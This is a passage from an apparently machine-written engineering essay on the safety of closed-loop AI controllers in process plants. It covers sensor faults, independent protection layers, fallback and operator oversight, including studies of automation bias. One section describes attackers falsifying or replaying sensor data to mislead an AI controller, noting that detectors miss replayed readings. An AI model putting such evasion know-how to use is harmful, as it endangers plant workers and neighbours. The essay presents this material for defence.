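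The transmitter's wrong reading could also have caused an automatic loop to overfill the tower, depending on the setpoint. The operator had shut the valve that drained the tower, though the start-up procedure called for automatic control with a setpoint of 50%. Since the reading never fell below 50%, that loop would have opened the valve and probably prevented the overflow. But operators usually preferred a much higher level. With a setpoint of 95%, the loop would have closed the valve as the reading fell, and the tower would have kept filling.

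A mass balance would have exposed the error hours earlier. At 10:10 the meters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was also wrong, as probably nothing was leaving. But even by these figures, the tower was gaining about 105,000 litres an hour, enough to raise the level by roughly nine metres an hour. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens and didn't calculate the balance. After an explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven in 1994, the British safety regulator had recommended that control systems include mass balance summaries.

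The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the accident on organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP, so the transmitter was not the sole cause. But an AI controller connected to that transmitter would have received the same false level reading.

### What detectors catch and miss

Redundant sensors are the most direct defence. If two sensors disagree, it may be unclear which is wrong. With three, the plant can use the middle reading, which stays within the range of the two good readings even if the third is wrong. Redundancy fails if the sensors share a cause of error, such as a leaking duct or the wrong calibration gas. Backup sensors also need regular testing, since the failed switch at Texas City looked the same as a working one that hadn't been triggered.

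Mass and energy balances combine readings from different instruments, but small errors in each instrument limit what the balances can detect. If the flows into and out of a vessel are both about 100 tonnes an hour and each meter has a typical error of 2%, the difference has a typical error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 tonnes an hour, so a leak of one tonne an hour would not stand out in a single reading. Averaging reduces random errors but not a constant bias in either meter.

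Engineers can also compare several models and distrust an action when their predictions disagree, as the chiller controller did with its ten networks. This helps in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't help with a biased sensor if all ten networks receive the same false reading or learned from the same flawed records.

Drift monitoring tracks whether a model's prediction errors are growing. Daily retraining can hide sensor drift from the monitor, because the model adapts to the drifting sensor's readings before the errors become large enough to raise an alarm. The monitor therefore needs a reference that doesn't drift with the model, such as a laboratory sample or a fixed older version of the model.

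In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) measured how well 11 automatic detectors find disturbances in plant data. He added the same kinds of synthetic disturbance to recordings from a real sodium test loop and from the Tennessee Eastman simulator. Each detector was limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day if it makes one decision every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each group missed, for disturbances large enough to be unusual but still within normal limits. The classical group uses established statistical methods.

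| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 94% | 99% | 0% | 66% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 0% | 99% | 0% | 10% |
| Small, plausible setpoint changes | 0% | 88% | 0% | 99% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

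Results from the simulator predicted miss rates on the real plant poorly, especially for neural networks. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop when they tested 30 detectors on data from two pilot-scale distillation processes, and no method was best throughout.

The zeros for classical detectors are encouraging, but they overstate how well any one detector works, because each is the best result from four methods. A plant that ran all four to get the same coverage could have up to 12 false alarms a day. A detector that misses 90% of faulty readings may still catch a lasting fault, because it would flag about 12 of the 120 readings in an hour, compared with about one false alarm every eight hours. Blakely also tested the detectors on periods that were part of their training data, and the plant was almost always in steady operation.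 The results are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on later data or during a start-up like the one at Texas City. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) also cautions that a detector trained in one operating mode may not work in another.

Which faults a detector misses depends on what it measures. One of Blakely's detectors measured how fast readings changed, and it scored sensors stuck at a fixed value as less suspicious than healthy ones, because healthy readings always show some noise. A detector that compared the levels of related readings separated the stuck sensors from normal data almost perfectly. Two detectors that measure different things are therefore more useful to a plant than two versions of the same method. Blakely did not test engineered mass balances or disagreement between control models, so these miss rates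 don't apply to them.

### Falsified data and remote access

An attacker who can alter readings can cause any of these errors deliberately. Raising the oxygen reading by 0.8 points would affect the boiler in the same way as the faulty analyser, and the attacker could also keep the carbon monoxide reading low. CISA warns that attackers may manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to cause wrong outputs or bypass safety measures. It adds that collecting a plant's operating data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

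Replayed data is especially hard to recognise from the values alone, because every reading was once genuine. All of Blakely's detectors essentially failed on it. He notes that an attacker who adapted to them would be stronger than the one he simulated. Authenticated messages with time stamps or sequence numbers can reveal a replay, provided the attacker hasn't compromised the sensor itself. Operators can also make a small, safe change to a valve and check that the readings respond.

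If a remote AI system needs a connection to write setpoints, the plant can open that connection only when needed, restrict which setpoints the AI can write, and enforce the permitted ranges in the distributed control system. At least one measurement of each dangerous variable should reach the protection system by a path that can't be altered by the AI or through its remote connection.

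## Whether independent protection makes the optimiser safe

A plant with a biased sensor and a flawed AI controller can still be safe if something else stops the process before it does harm. For example, a boiler's low-water trip cuts the fuel whether an operator, a PID loop or a neural network let the water level fall. The strongest case for closed-loop AI is that separate systems keep the optimiser's errors from hurting anyone.

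One argument for relying on independent protection is that engineers can test it. A simple trip compares one measurement with one number and closes one valve, whereas nobody knows how to prove that a neural network with a hundred inputs will always choose well. Process plants have also never relied on perfect control. After a fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which sets out how to calculate the risk of overfilling a tank. Analysts who follow it must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if the plant's own records look better. On this view, an AI controller is another fallible controller backed by the same protection.

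The plant is safe on this argument only if five things are true:

1. Every serious hazard that the AI could cause has a protective function that prevents it.
2. Each function acts at the right limit, early enough to work.
3. The functions still work when the AI fails, whatever made it fail.
4. The AI does not make demands on them much more frequent.
5. The fallback from AI control is itself safe.

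ENEOS kept its interlocks active, and Google kept conventional rules ready as a backup. Those precautions help keep protection independent of the AI and provide a fallback, but they don't show that the interlocks cover every hazard, or that the process triggers them no more often than it did before AI control.

### What a layer of protection is worth

Safety engineers treat each barrier between a fault and an accident as a layer of protection. A pressure vessel might have an alarm that an operator answers, an SIS that shuts off the feed, and a relief valve. The Process Safety Leadership Group counts a layer only if it is effective, is independent of the other layers and of the initial fault, and can be checked, for example by a realistic test. To be effective, a layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time, so a high-level alarm doesn't count if nobody is there to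 close the valve.

The basic calculation is

accident frequency = demand frequency × probability that protection fails

The probability of failure comes largely from hidden faults, such as a seized shut-off valve. Suppose an SIS develops such a fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. Each fault then goes unnoticed for about half a year on average, so the SIS is out of action 0.5 ÷ 50 = 1% of the time, and the probability of failure is 0.01.

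| Demands a year | Probability that the SIS fails | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

The SIS is identical in the first two rows, and an inspector who examined it would find nothing wrong. But if an AI controller raises the demands on it from one a decade to one a year, accidents become ten times as frequent. Across 100 such plants, accidents would rise from one a decade to one a year. To restore the original risk, the owner would need an SIS that fails a tenth as often.

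The formula is most accurate when demands are much rarer than tests. With one demand and one test a year, the true figure in this example is nearer 0.007 than 0.01, because a fault can cause only one accident before someone discovers it. For the same reason, the accident frequency can't exceed 0.02 a year, the rate at which the hidden faults arise, however many demands there are.

When a plant has several layers of protection, analysts multiply the demand rate by each layer's probability of failure. Suppose the accident would kill between two and ten people, the alarm and operator fail one time in ten, and the SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. With 0.1 demands a year, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million a year. The Process Safety Leadership Group treats anything below that as broadly acceptable for an accident of this size. With one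 demand a year, the frequency is one in 100,000 a year, which is tolerable only if the owner has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI project that makes demands more frequent can therefore move a plant into a stricter category without changing its protection.

### Hazards without a trip

*Perspectives on AI and safety instrumented systems* (Lundteigen, 2024) describes a safety instrumented system as a set of functions, each with a reliability target from a hazard analysis. If the analysis misses a hazard, the system has no function for it.

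Slow damage often has none. A high-temperature trip, for instance, does nothing about the swings within the limit that eventually crack a steam header.

Toxic by-products can escape in the same way. Suppose a plant burns a poisonous waste vapour at 850°C, which destroys 99.9% of it. To save fuel, an optimiser lowers the temperature to 800°C, where the burner destroys only 99%, so the stack releases ten times as much vapour. The flame is steady and nothing overheats, so a trip designed to detect flame failure and high temperature does not activate.

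A trip can also endanger neighbouring plants. When the SIS cuts the fuel to a boiler, the boiler is safe, but the plants it supplies lose their steam. If that steam drives the pump that cools a reactor, shutting down the boiler starts an emergency at the reactor. The Process Safety Leadership Group tells analysts to consider losses of steam, electricity, cooling water and instrument air as possible causes of an accident.

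The same guidance gives a smaller example, a vessel that separates gas from liquid. If the liquid level falls too low, a trip closes the outlet valve to keep gas out of the liquid line. But with the outlet closed and the feed still running, the level rises until liquid could enter the gas line, and a second, high-level trip has to act. An optimiser that kept the level low would therefore put more demands on the high-level trip as well as the low-level one.

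The best reply is that owners can add protective functions, which don't have to be trips. They can add a monthly cap on temperature swings, an analyser on the stack that restores the old burner temperature, or a second source of steam for the cooling pump. This works for every hazard that someone has thought of. But the existing hazard study probably describes the plant as people used to run it, and an optimiser may find combinations of settings that no operator ever tried. Owners need to repeat the study to cover everything the AI is permitted to do, including actions it hasn't yet taken.

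Safeguards inside the AI don't cover what independent protection misses. Koelemij (2026), in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, distinguishes between protecting the AI and protecting the process. The waste burner's controller could be secure and free of bugs while the stack releases ten times as much poison.

### Limits set for another way of running

A trip setting depends on how fast the process can change. Suppose a storage tank has room for 70 cubic metres of fuel above its trip level, and the inlet valve takes six minutes to stop the flow. If fuel arrives at 600 cubic metres an hour, up to 60 cubic metres enter after the trip, and the tank can hold them. At 900 cubic metres an hour, up to 90 enter and the tank can overflow, even though the sensor, logic and valve all worked as designed.

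An optimiser that raises throughput can therefore make a correct limit wrong. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns of a similar problem. Analysts often estimate a lower risk because a site fills a tank only a few times a year, or because the tank usually stands so low that a normal delivery couldn't overfill it. These conditions can change during ordinary business, and the site's procedures for reviewing changes may miss them. Optimisers change conditions like these, possibly every few minutes.

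Engineers can solve this by setting the trip for the highest flow that the pumps can physically deliver. No controller, learned or otherwise, can then fill the tank too fast for the trip to stop it in time. But the tank can't be filled as high, which gives up some of the capacity the optimiser was meant to use. To give up less capacity, engineers can instead cap the flow in the DCS at the value the analysts assumed. The trip then works only while the cap does, so the cap is part of the protection. The plant has to test the cap and control who can change it, and the trip is no longer fully independent of the DCS.

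### What the AI and the protection can share

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the layers fail independently. If the fault that misleads the controller also disables the trip, the probability that protection fails is 1 for that demand. Even a few such cases dominate the total. With 0.1 demands a year, of which one in 20 comes from a shared fault,

accident frequency = 0.095 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.006 a year

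That is about six times the figure for a fully independent SIS. A better SIS would hardly reduce it, because 0.005 of the 0.006 comes from the shared fault.

| What they share | How one fault defeats both |
|---|---|
| A level sensor | It reads low, so the AI keeps filling and the trip sees a normal level |
| A valve | It sticks open, so neither the AI nor the trip can stop the flow |
| A computer | It crashes with the valves where the AI left them, and the trip logic stops too |
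| A network or power supply | The AI loses its data at the moment the alarms go dead |
| An engineering assumption | The AI's simulator and the trip setting both use the same wrong density for the liquid |

*Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a safety notice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a case in which control and protection shared a computer. Fuel terminals use these units to recover petrol vapour by absorbing it in liquid. In the unit that HSE investigated, the overfill protection, emergency shutdown and overheating protection all depended on the ordinary control system. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open and disabled the overfill protection. Pressure from the storage tank then pushed liquid through the unit and out of the stack that normally released clean air.

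HSE cites the standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS). Under this standard, the control system and the SIS may not share a device if its failure could both create a need for the SIS to act and stop it from acting, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that sensors and valves typically contribute most to control-system failures, so these should be separated first. It also credits an alarm that comes through the control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Some companies go further and refuse to count two functions separately if they run on the same processor.

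Adding an AI to the DCS often leaves the hardware of a separately wired SIS unchanged, as a supplier may point out. The owner can check this by tracing each sensor, card, cable and software permission. Shared assumptions are harder to trace because they don't appear on a wiring diagram. At Texas City, the level transmitter wasn't calibrated for the density of the hot liquid. If engineers had used the same wrong density to build the controller's simulator and set a level trip, the controller and the trip would have shared the error despite having separate instruments. Having a different team derive the trip settings from different data gives some protection against this.

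### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

The accident at Buncefield, north of London, did not involve AI, but it shows how two safeguards with no common hardware can still fail together. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and was designed to trigger alarms at three increasing heights. An independent high-level switch, set above all three, was designed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

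According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of major hazard sites in England and Wales, the gauge on a petrol tank at Buncefield stuck at 03:05 while the tank continued to fill. All three alarms depended on that gauge's reading, so none sounded. The high-level switch didn't act either, and by 05:37 petrol was pouring from vents in the roof. The vapour spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01, probably when a spark from the firewater pump ignited it. Over 40 people were injured and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because the explosion happened early on a Sunday.

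The switch had failed because of a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal operation. Lowering it disabled the switch, because that position was only for tanks that needed a low-level alarm. The design relied on a padlock to hold the lever horizontal. The contractor's staff apparently thought it was there to deter tampering, and they never fitted it. After each test, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it. A test meant to keep the probability of failure low could therefore leave the switch certain to fail.

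The gauge and the switch failed for different mechanical reasons, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and nobody recorded the failures in the site's defect log. In 2004 the tank stayed in service for about three months after staff knew that the previous switch didn't work.

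Fourteen failures in 102 days is about 50 a year. If supervisors had overlooked one in ten of them until the tank was full, the switch would have had to act about five times a year. A switch with a 0.01 probability of failing each time would have allowed about one overflow every 20 years. With the switch disabled, the first failure that supervisors overlooked would have caused an overflow.

The COMAH Competent Authority observes that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was disabled. This is a warning against accepting a fallible optimiser on the grounds that the plant has independent protection. People who expect the protection to catch the controller's errors have less reason to fix the controller, and those who trust the controller have less reason to test the protection.

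Supervisors also used the alarms to control normal filling, although the alarms were meant as layers of protection. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and when space was short they let it reach "high-high" or go beyond. An optimiser with the alarm level as its constraint would use the alarms in the same way, and more consistently.

A defender of closed-loop AI could fairly object that all this is an argument for maintenance. A pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal would have prevented the disabled position, and the manufacturer added one afterwards. Later versions of the gauge software could also raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. But a plant's protection depends on the present condition of its SIS, so an owner who tolerates the AI's errors because the SIS is there needs recent evidence that it works. At Buncefield, auditors checked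 whether safety systems existed, but not whether anyone used them or they were effective.

### How many demands the AI adds

Estimates of demand frequency, or how often protection will have to act, were poor before anyone added AI. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined how fuel-storage sites made these estimates after Buncefield. The Process Safety Leadership Group, drawing on that review, reports that the sites' lists of possible causes of overfill were incomplete, so they may have underestimated demand frequency. The sites were also too optimistic about human error and ignored common-cause failures.

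An AI controller can place more demands on the protection system by running closer to limits, responding badly to a false reading or crashing at a bad moment. If its reward doesn't count trips, it may also return the plant to the same operating point after a restart and trip it again. Locking the AI out after every trip until an engineer has found the cause prevents this.

But an AI might equally reduce demands on the SIS. Smoother control keeps variables away from their limits if the owner leaves the old margin in place. People also make mistakes. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a weekly task with a 1% chance of a particular error each time, which amounts to 0.52 errors a year. If an AI took over that task and failed less often, demands on the SIS would fall. Because an AI could increase or reduce demands, the owner has to measure the difference.

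Measuring the rate of demands on the protection system takes longer than most trials last. Suppose an AI has raised that rate from 0.1 to 1 a year. If demands arrive at random, the plant still has a 37% chance of getting through its first year without one. Ruling out a rate of 1 a year with 95% confidence would take three years without a demand, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 would take 30. Thirty plants could supply the same evidence in a year, but only if they really were similar and all reported their demands.

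Owners therefore need to count something more common, such as high-level alarms or minutes spent within a set distance of the trip point. If these rise after the AI starts, demands will probably rise too, and owners can widen the margin before the SIS has to act. A fall is less conclusive, because an AI could remove the small daily disturbances but add a rare large one, which would reduce the number of alarms while increasing the risk.

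### Handing control back

Fallback is itself a sequence of control actions, so it can also cause an accident. This could happen, for example, when a PI controller takes over a boiler's air damper from an AI that had been moving it directly.

CISA advises owners to set performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. The check that triggers this handover should run outside the AI software, because a program that has crashed can't report its own crash. The AI might, for example, increase a counter every five seconds, and the DCS would take over if the counter stopped for 15 seconds. Other triggers could be old readings, an output outside the permitted range, or a variable that comes too close to its limit. After a handover, the AI should stay off until someone restores it. Otherwise control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

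Next, the DCS has to handle the AI's outputs. Freezing them is simple, and often right for a setpoint in steady operation. But freezing a valve can let a dangerous flow continue. In the vapour recovery unit, the failed control system held the valves open, which sent the liquid out of the stack. Each output therefore needs its own fallback. A fuel valve may have to close and a cooling valve may have to open, while the air damper has to keep moving with the load, which requires a working control loop.

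The incoming controller's state must then match the plant. Suppose the AI is holding the damper at 60% open, while the accumulated (integral) part of the incoming controller's output has drifted to 33%. The oxygen is one percentage point below the setpoint, and the proportional part adds 2% of damper opening for each point of error. At handover the controller's output would be 33 + 2 = 35%, and the damper would start to close from 60%. The boiler, already short of oxygen, would lose much of its air while the fuel was still burning at the old rate.

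To prevent this, the waiting controller continuously recalculates its accumulated part so that its output equals the actual damper position:

accumulated part = actual output − proportional part = 60 − 2 = 58%

Its first output is then 58 + 2 = 60%, and the damper moves gradually from there. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer. The setpoint should also change gradually. If the AI was aiming for 2.0% oxygen and the conventional scheme uses 3.0%, the DCS can raise the setpoint by 0.1 points a minute and reach 3.0% in ten minutes.

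Finally, the conventional controller has to bring the plant to a stable condition from wherever the AI left it, which may be outside the range engineers tuned the controller for. For example, an AI that has found a more profitable operating point near the limit of the cooling system may have taken the plant beyond what the controller can handle. One remedy is to prevent the AI from taking the plant into any state from which the controller can't recover. A predictive filter can enforce this, provided its safe plan consists of the moves the controller would actually make.

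Switching the AI off is most dangerous in the middle of a change. Suppose an AI raises the feed to a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. The cooling removes 1,000 kilowatts, and the extra feed will raise the heat to 1,200 kilowatts over the next few minutes. The AI plans to open the cooling valve as the heat develops. Before it does, an operator sees the temperature start to climb, distrusts the AI and switches it off, and the DCS freezes the outputs. The feed stays high and the cooling stays at its old value, which leaves 200 kilowatts to warm the reactor. If the contents weigh five tonnes and take 4 kilojoules to heat each kilogram by 1°C, the temperature rises by

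200 ÷ (5,000 × 4) = 0.01°C a second

or 6°C in ten minutes. In practice it would rise faster, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter and release more heat. The operator responded sensibly to a rising temperature and removed the only controller that was about to correct it.

The fallback here should start a temperature loop that can open the cooling valve, and bring the feed back down at a controlled rate. Cutting the feed at once might be right for this reactor but wrong for one where the feed helps to cool the contents. Engineers have to work out the right fallback for each kind of change the AI makes, and test handovers in a simulator at the worst moments as well as in steady operation. CISA asks operators to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. If the fallback is manual control, the procedure also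 has to leave a person enough time to take over.

Some handovers will go wrong anyway, and the SIS then has to act. If the AI hands back control 20 times a year, and one handover in 50 upsets the plant badly enough to cause a trip, that adds 0.4 demands a year to the original 0.1. The accident frequency then rises fivefold, even if the AI never chose a bad action while in control.

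## What operators can and cannot catch

Control-room operators are also a layer of protection. British guidance allows up to a tenfold reduction in risk for a control-system alarm, but the operator who responds must prevent nine in ten accidents to achieve the full reduction. An AI controller changes how likely the operator is to succeed, sometimes for the better, depending on the operator's role.

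### Four jobs for a person

| Job | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The proposed change, its expected effect and readings the AI doesn't control | Enough to check before the action is due | Could have made the decision unaided | To refuse without having to defend it |
| Watch, with a stop control | The AI's mode, the trends and the margins | From noticing a problem to reaching the limit | Can spot odd behaviour and run the plant without the AI | To stop the AI without asking |
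| Answer alarms | An alarm that points to the problem | From the alarm to the limit | Has practised diagnosis and recovery | To cut the feed or shut down the unit |
| Review records | The AI's inputs, actions and overrides, with times | Days or weeks | Knows the process and some statistics | To restrict the AI or withdraw it |

Operators can approve each of the AI's actions only if the plant can wait for their decision. A controller that acts every five minutes, like Google's, would need 96 approvals in an eight-hour shift, which would take 40% of the operator's time at two minutes each. One that acts every 30 seconds would need 960, too many for anyone to check. ENEOS's operators could review the AI's valve settings during its advisory period partly because the column needed adjusting only about every 15 minutes.

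An operator with a stop control has less work to do but must be more alert, because they have to notice problems without a prompt. The plant also needs a reliable automatic fallback, since stopping an AI halfway through a change can make things worse. An operator who responds to alarms doesn't need to keep watch, but depends on the sensors that trigger the alarms.

Records are the best place to find slow damage, such as fouling that makes a cooling valve open a little further every month. An operator on an eight-hour shift would see nothing unusual. However, someone reviewing the records can't prevent an accident that happens the same day.

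### How long there is to act

If a variable drifts at a steady rate,

time to the limit = margin ÷ drift rate

Suppose a reactor's temperature starts rising 0.5°C a minute. The operator needs three minutes to notice, three to find the cause and one to act, and the reactor takes another three to respond. The correction takes effect after ten minutes, and by then the temperature has risen 5°C.

| | 10°C margin | 4°C margin |
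|---|---|---|
| Drift reaches the limit after | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Correction takes effect after | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Highest temperature | 5°C below the limit | 1°C above the limit |

The same operator who succeeds in the first case fails in the second. An optimiser that moves the setpoint 6°C closer to the limit therefore removes a layer of protection, even though the alarm and the operator are unchanged. If the risk calculation was based on the operator stopping nine in ten such events, losing that protection makes accidents of this kind ten times as frequent.

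An earlier alarm helps only a little. The operator takes three minutes to notice the problem if the alarm is set 1.5°C above normal. To finish within eight minutes, the operator would need the alarm after one minute, at 0.5°C above normal. If the temperature ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the 1.5°C alarm would be on about 0.1% of the time and the 0.5°C alarm about 16%, so operators would soon stop taking the earlier alarm seriously.

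It is better to calculate the margin from the drift rate and the operator's response time. If the temperature drifts by 0.5°C a minute and the operator takes ten minutes to respond, the margin has to be more than 5°C, and the DCS can stop the AI from using it. The drift rate should come from the worst fault the plant expects the operator to handle. At 2°C a minute, even the 10°C margin lasts only five minutes, so the response has to be automatic.

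### Bainbridge's argument

Ten minutes may also be optimistic for someone who has had little to do for months. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest. That includes taking over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary running, even though operators no longer do the ordinary running that maintained their skill.

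Her argument covers several abilities that decay or never form:

- **Manual control.** An experienced operator changes a process in a few moves and it settles smoothly. One who is out of practice makes it oscillate, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.
- **Knowledge of the plant.** People recall what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were living off the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.
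- **A picture of the present state.** Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry starts without that picture.

According to Bainbridge, even a motivated person monitoring a plant can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant uses it because it weighs more variables, faster, than a person can. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

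Her remedies depend on how quickly the process can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, an operator may have time to work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, well-rehearsed responses can give the operator time to think, but they require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. For failures that take seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. She also suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

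*Ironies of Automation* is short and argues mainly from other people's studies, so it doesn't estimate how large these effects are. It also shouldn't be read as a case for removing the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends it by arguing that people's varied, flexible behaviour is an asset and that few training schemes, procedures or automated systems would work without it. The ENEOS operators who rang to ask whether they could stop the AI showed this useful flexibility by departing from routine, even though the AI turned out to be keeping the column on specification.

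### Wrong advice in a simulated space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested some of these effects with AutoCAMS, a simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. The equipment runs automatically until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor. The operator then has to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes.

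The 56 participants were engineering students who had been trained on the system the day before. One group of 14 worked unaided, and the other three groups had software that diagnosed each fault. The software gave one group only the diagnosis and gave another a list of actions as well. For the last group, it also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. The researchers warned everyone who had the software that it could be wrong and told them to check it.

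Aided participants diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly on the first attempt, compared with about 91% for the unaided group over the same period. They were also faster. The group with the most automated aid took 21 seconds on average to order the right repair, while the other two aided groups took 28. That group also kept the oxygen in range better and reported the largest fall in workload.

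After 18 correct diagnoses, the software gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 aided participants (43%) followed it. The rate ranged from 36% to 50% across the aided groups, but those differences could easily be chance. Only one of the 14 unaided participants misdiagnosed the same fault. Psychologists call it automation bias when people let a machine's advice replace their own examination of the evidence.

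Whether the aid is worth having depends on what one counts. Over all 19 faults, aided participants were right about

(18 × 100% + 1 × 57%) ÷ 19 ≈ 98%

of the time, so the aid cut wrong diagnoses from 9% to about 2%. If people followed wrong advice equally often at other levels of reliability, an aid would improve their overall accuracy whenever it was right more than about 79% of the time. But as a check on the software, the participants missed 43% of its errors, far more than the one in ten that a tenfold reduction in risk allows. A plant that counts the approving operator as protection against the AI needs this second figure.

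Of the 18 people who followed the wrong advice, 11 had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so laziness doesn't fully explain the errors. Those who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. A log of which screens an operator opened is therefore poor evidence that the operator checked the advice.

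A second experiment explored this with 88 students, who all used the most automated aid. For half of them, the software had already failed once at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20%). Five of the 11 who followed it had looked at all the necessary data, but four of those five couldn't report it correctly afterwards. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low.

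Experiencing one failure apparently made people check more carefully, and they continued to do so even as their trust recovered. There were only 11 errors in total, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a working computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulating failures during training avoids most of that problem, so it is an inexpensive precaution for any plant that introduces an AI.

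The evidence on lost skill is weaker. When participants in the first experiment went back to working without their aids after about two hours, their diagnoses were as accurate as before, and faster. Those who had carried out the repair actions themselves also controlled the capsule better than at the start, while those whose software had carried out the repairs got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects normally develop over months and years, so the experiment may understate them. CISA lists the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of relying on AI.

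People sometimes check more when more is automated. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others in which the most automated aid acted unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users spent longer cross-checking than users of a less automated aid and coped better when the automation broke down. This may be because they couldn't speed anything up by agreeing quickly. A plant could copy this delay for slow setpoint changes by making the approval button work only after a minute.

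The central finding extends beyond space capsules. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports that in an air-traffic-control task, compared with manual work, using an aid improved accuracy when the aid was right and increased errors when it was wrong.

### Trials in a simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment using a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and the analysis included 87 of them. Four groups received increasing amounts of support. The first had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures, the second also had a filter for unimportant alarms, and the third had on-screen procedures as well. The fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure for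 the current situation.

Each participant faced three faults. In the easiest, the pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply failed, and the backup started slowly. The hardest was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. Only a field worker could repair it, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

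| Support added | Two simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm filter | Little difference | Fewer failures |
| On-screen procedures | Faster adjustment in one | No clear change in outcome |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better outcomes in one | No clear change in outcome |

In the simpler cases, the gains from AI advice were very unlikely to be due to chance. When the nitrogen supply failed, participants with the AI also set the pump more accurately, and the consequences for the plant were less serious. The share of people who failed the task didn't change significantly in either case. In the alarm flood, the only clear effect was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues conclude that plants shouldn't rely too heavily on such systems in very demanding situations.

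The alarm filter's success in the flood is interesting, since a filter is much simpler than an AI adviser, but the evidence is shaky. The result was only moderately strong, and the paper reports almost 100 statistical tests, of which about five would look significant by chance. The filter group's cooling settings also matched the written procedure less closely. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI.

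*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 47 participants using the same simulator. About half received AI advice that included exact control values from a reinforcement learning agent. The study is part of the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation. The advised group reacted faster, reported a lower workload and stayed closer to the prescribed settings. But the two groups recovered the plant about equally well, and the advised group scored lower on questionnaires about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. The abstract's claim that awareness increased is hard to reconcile with those scores.

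An operator who recovers a plant faster but understands it less is better off until the advice stops or goes wrong. These trials were meant to give correct advice throughout, so they can't show how many participants would have caught an error.

### What a useful display shows

A screen can't restore lost practice, but it can save minutes. The examples below are for an AI that adjusts a boiler.

| The display shows | Example | Without it |
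|---|---|---|
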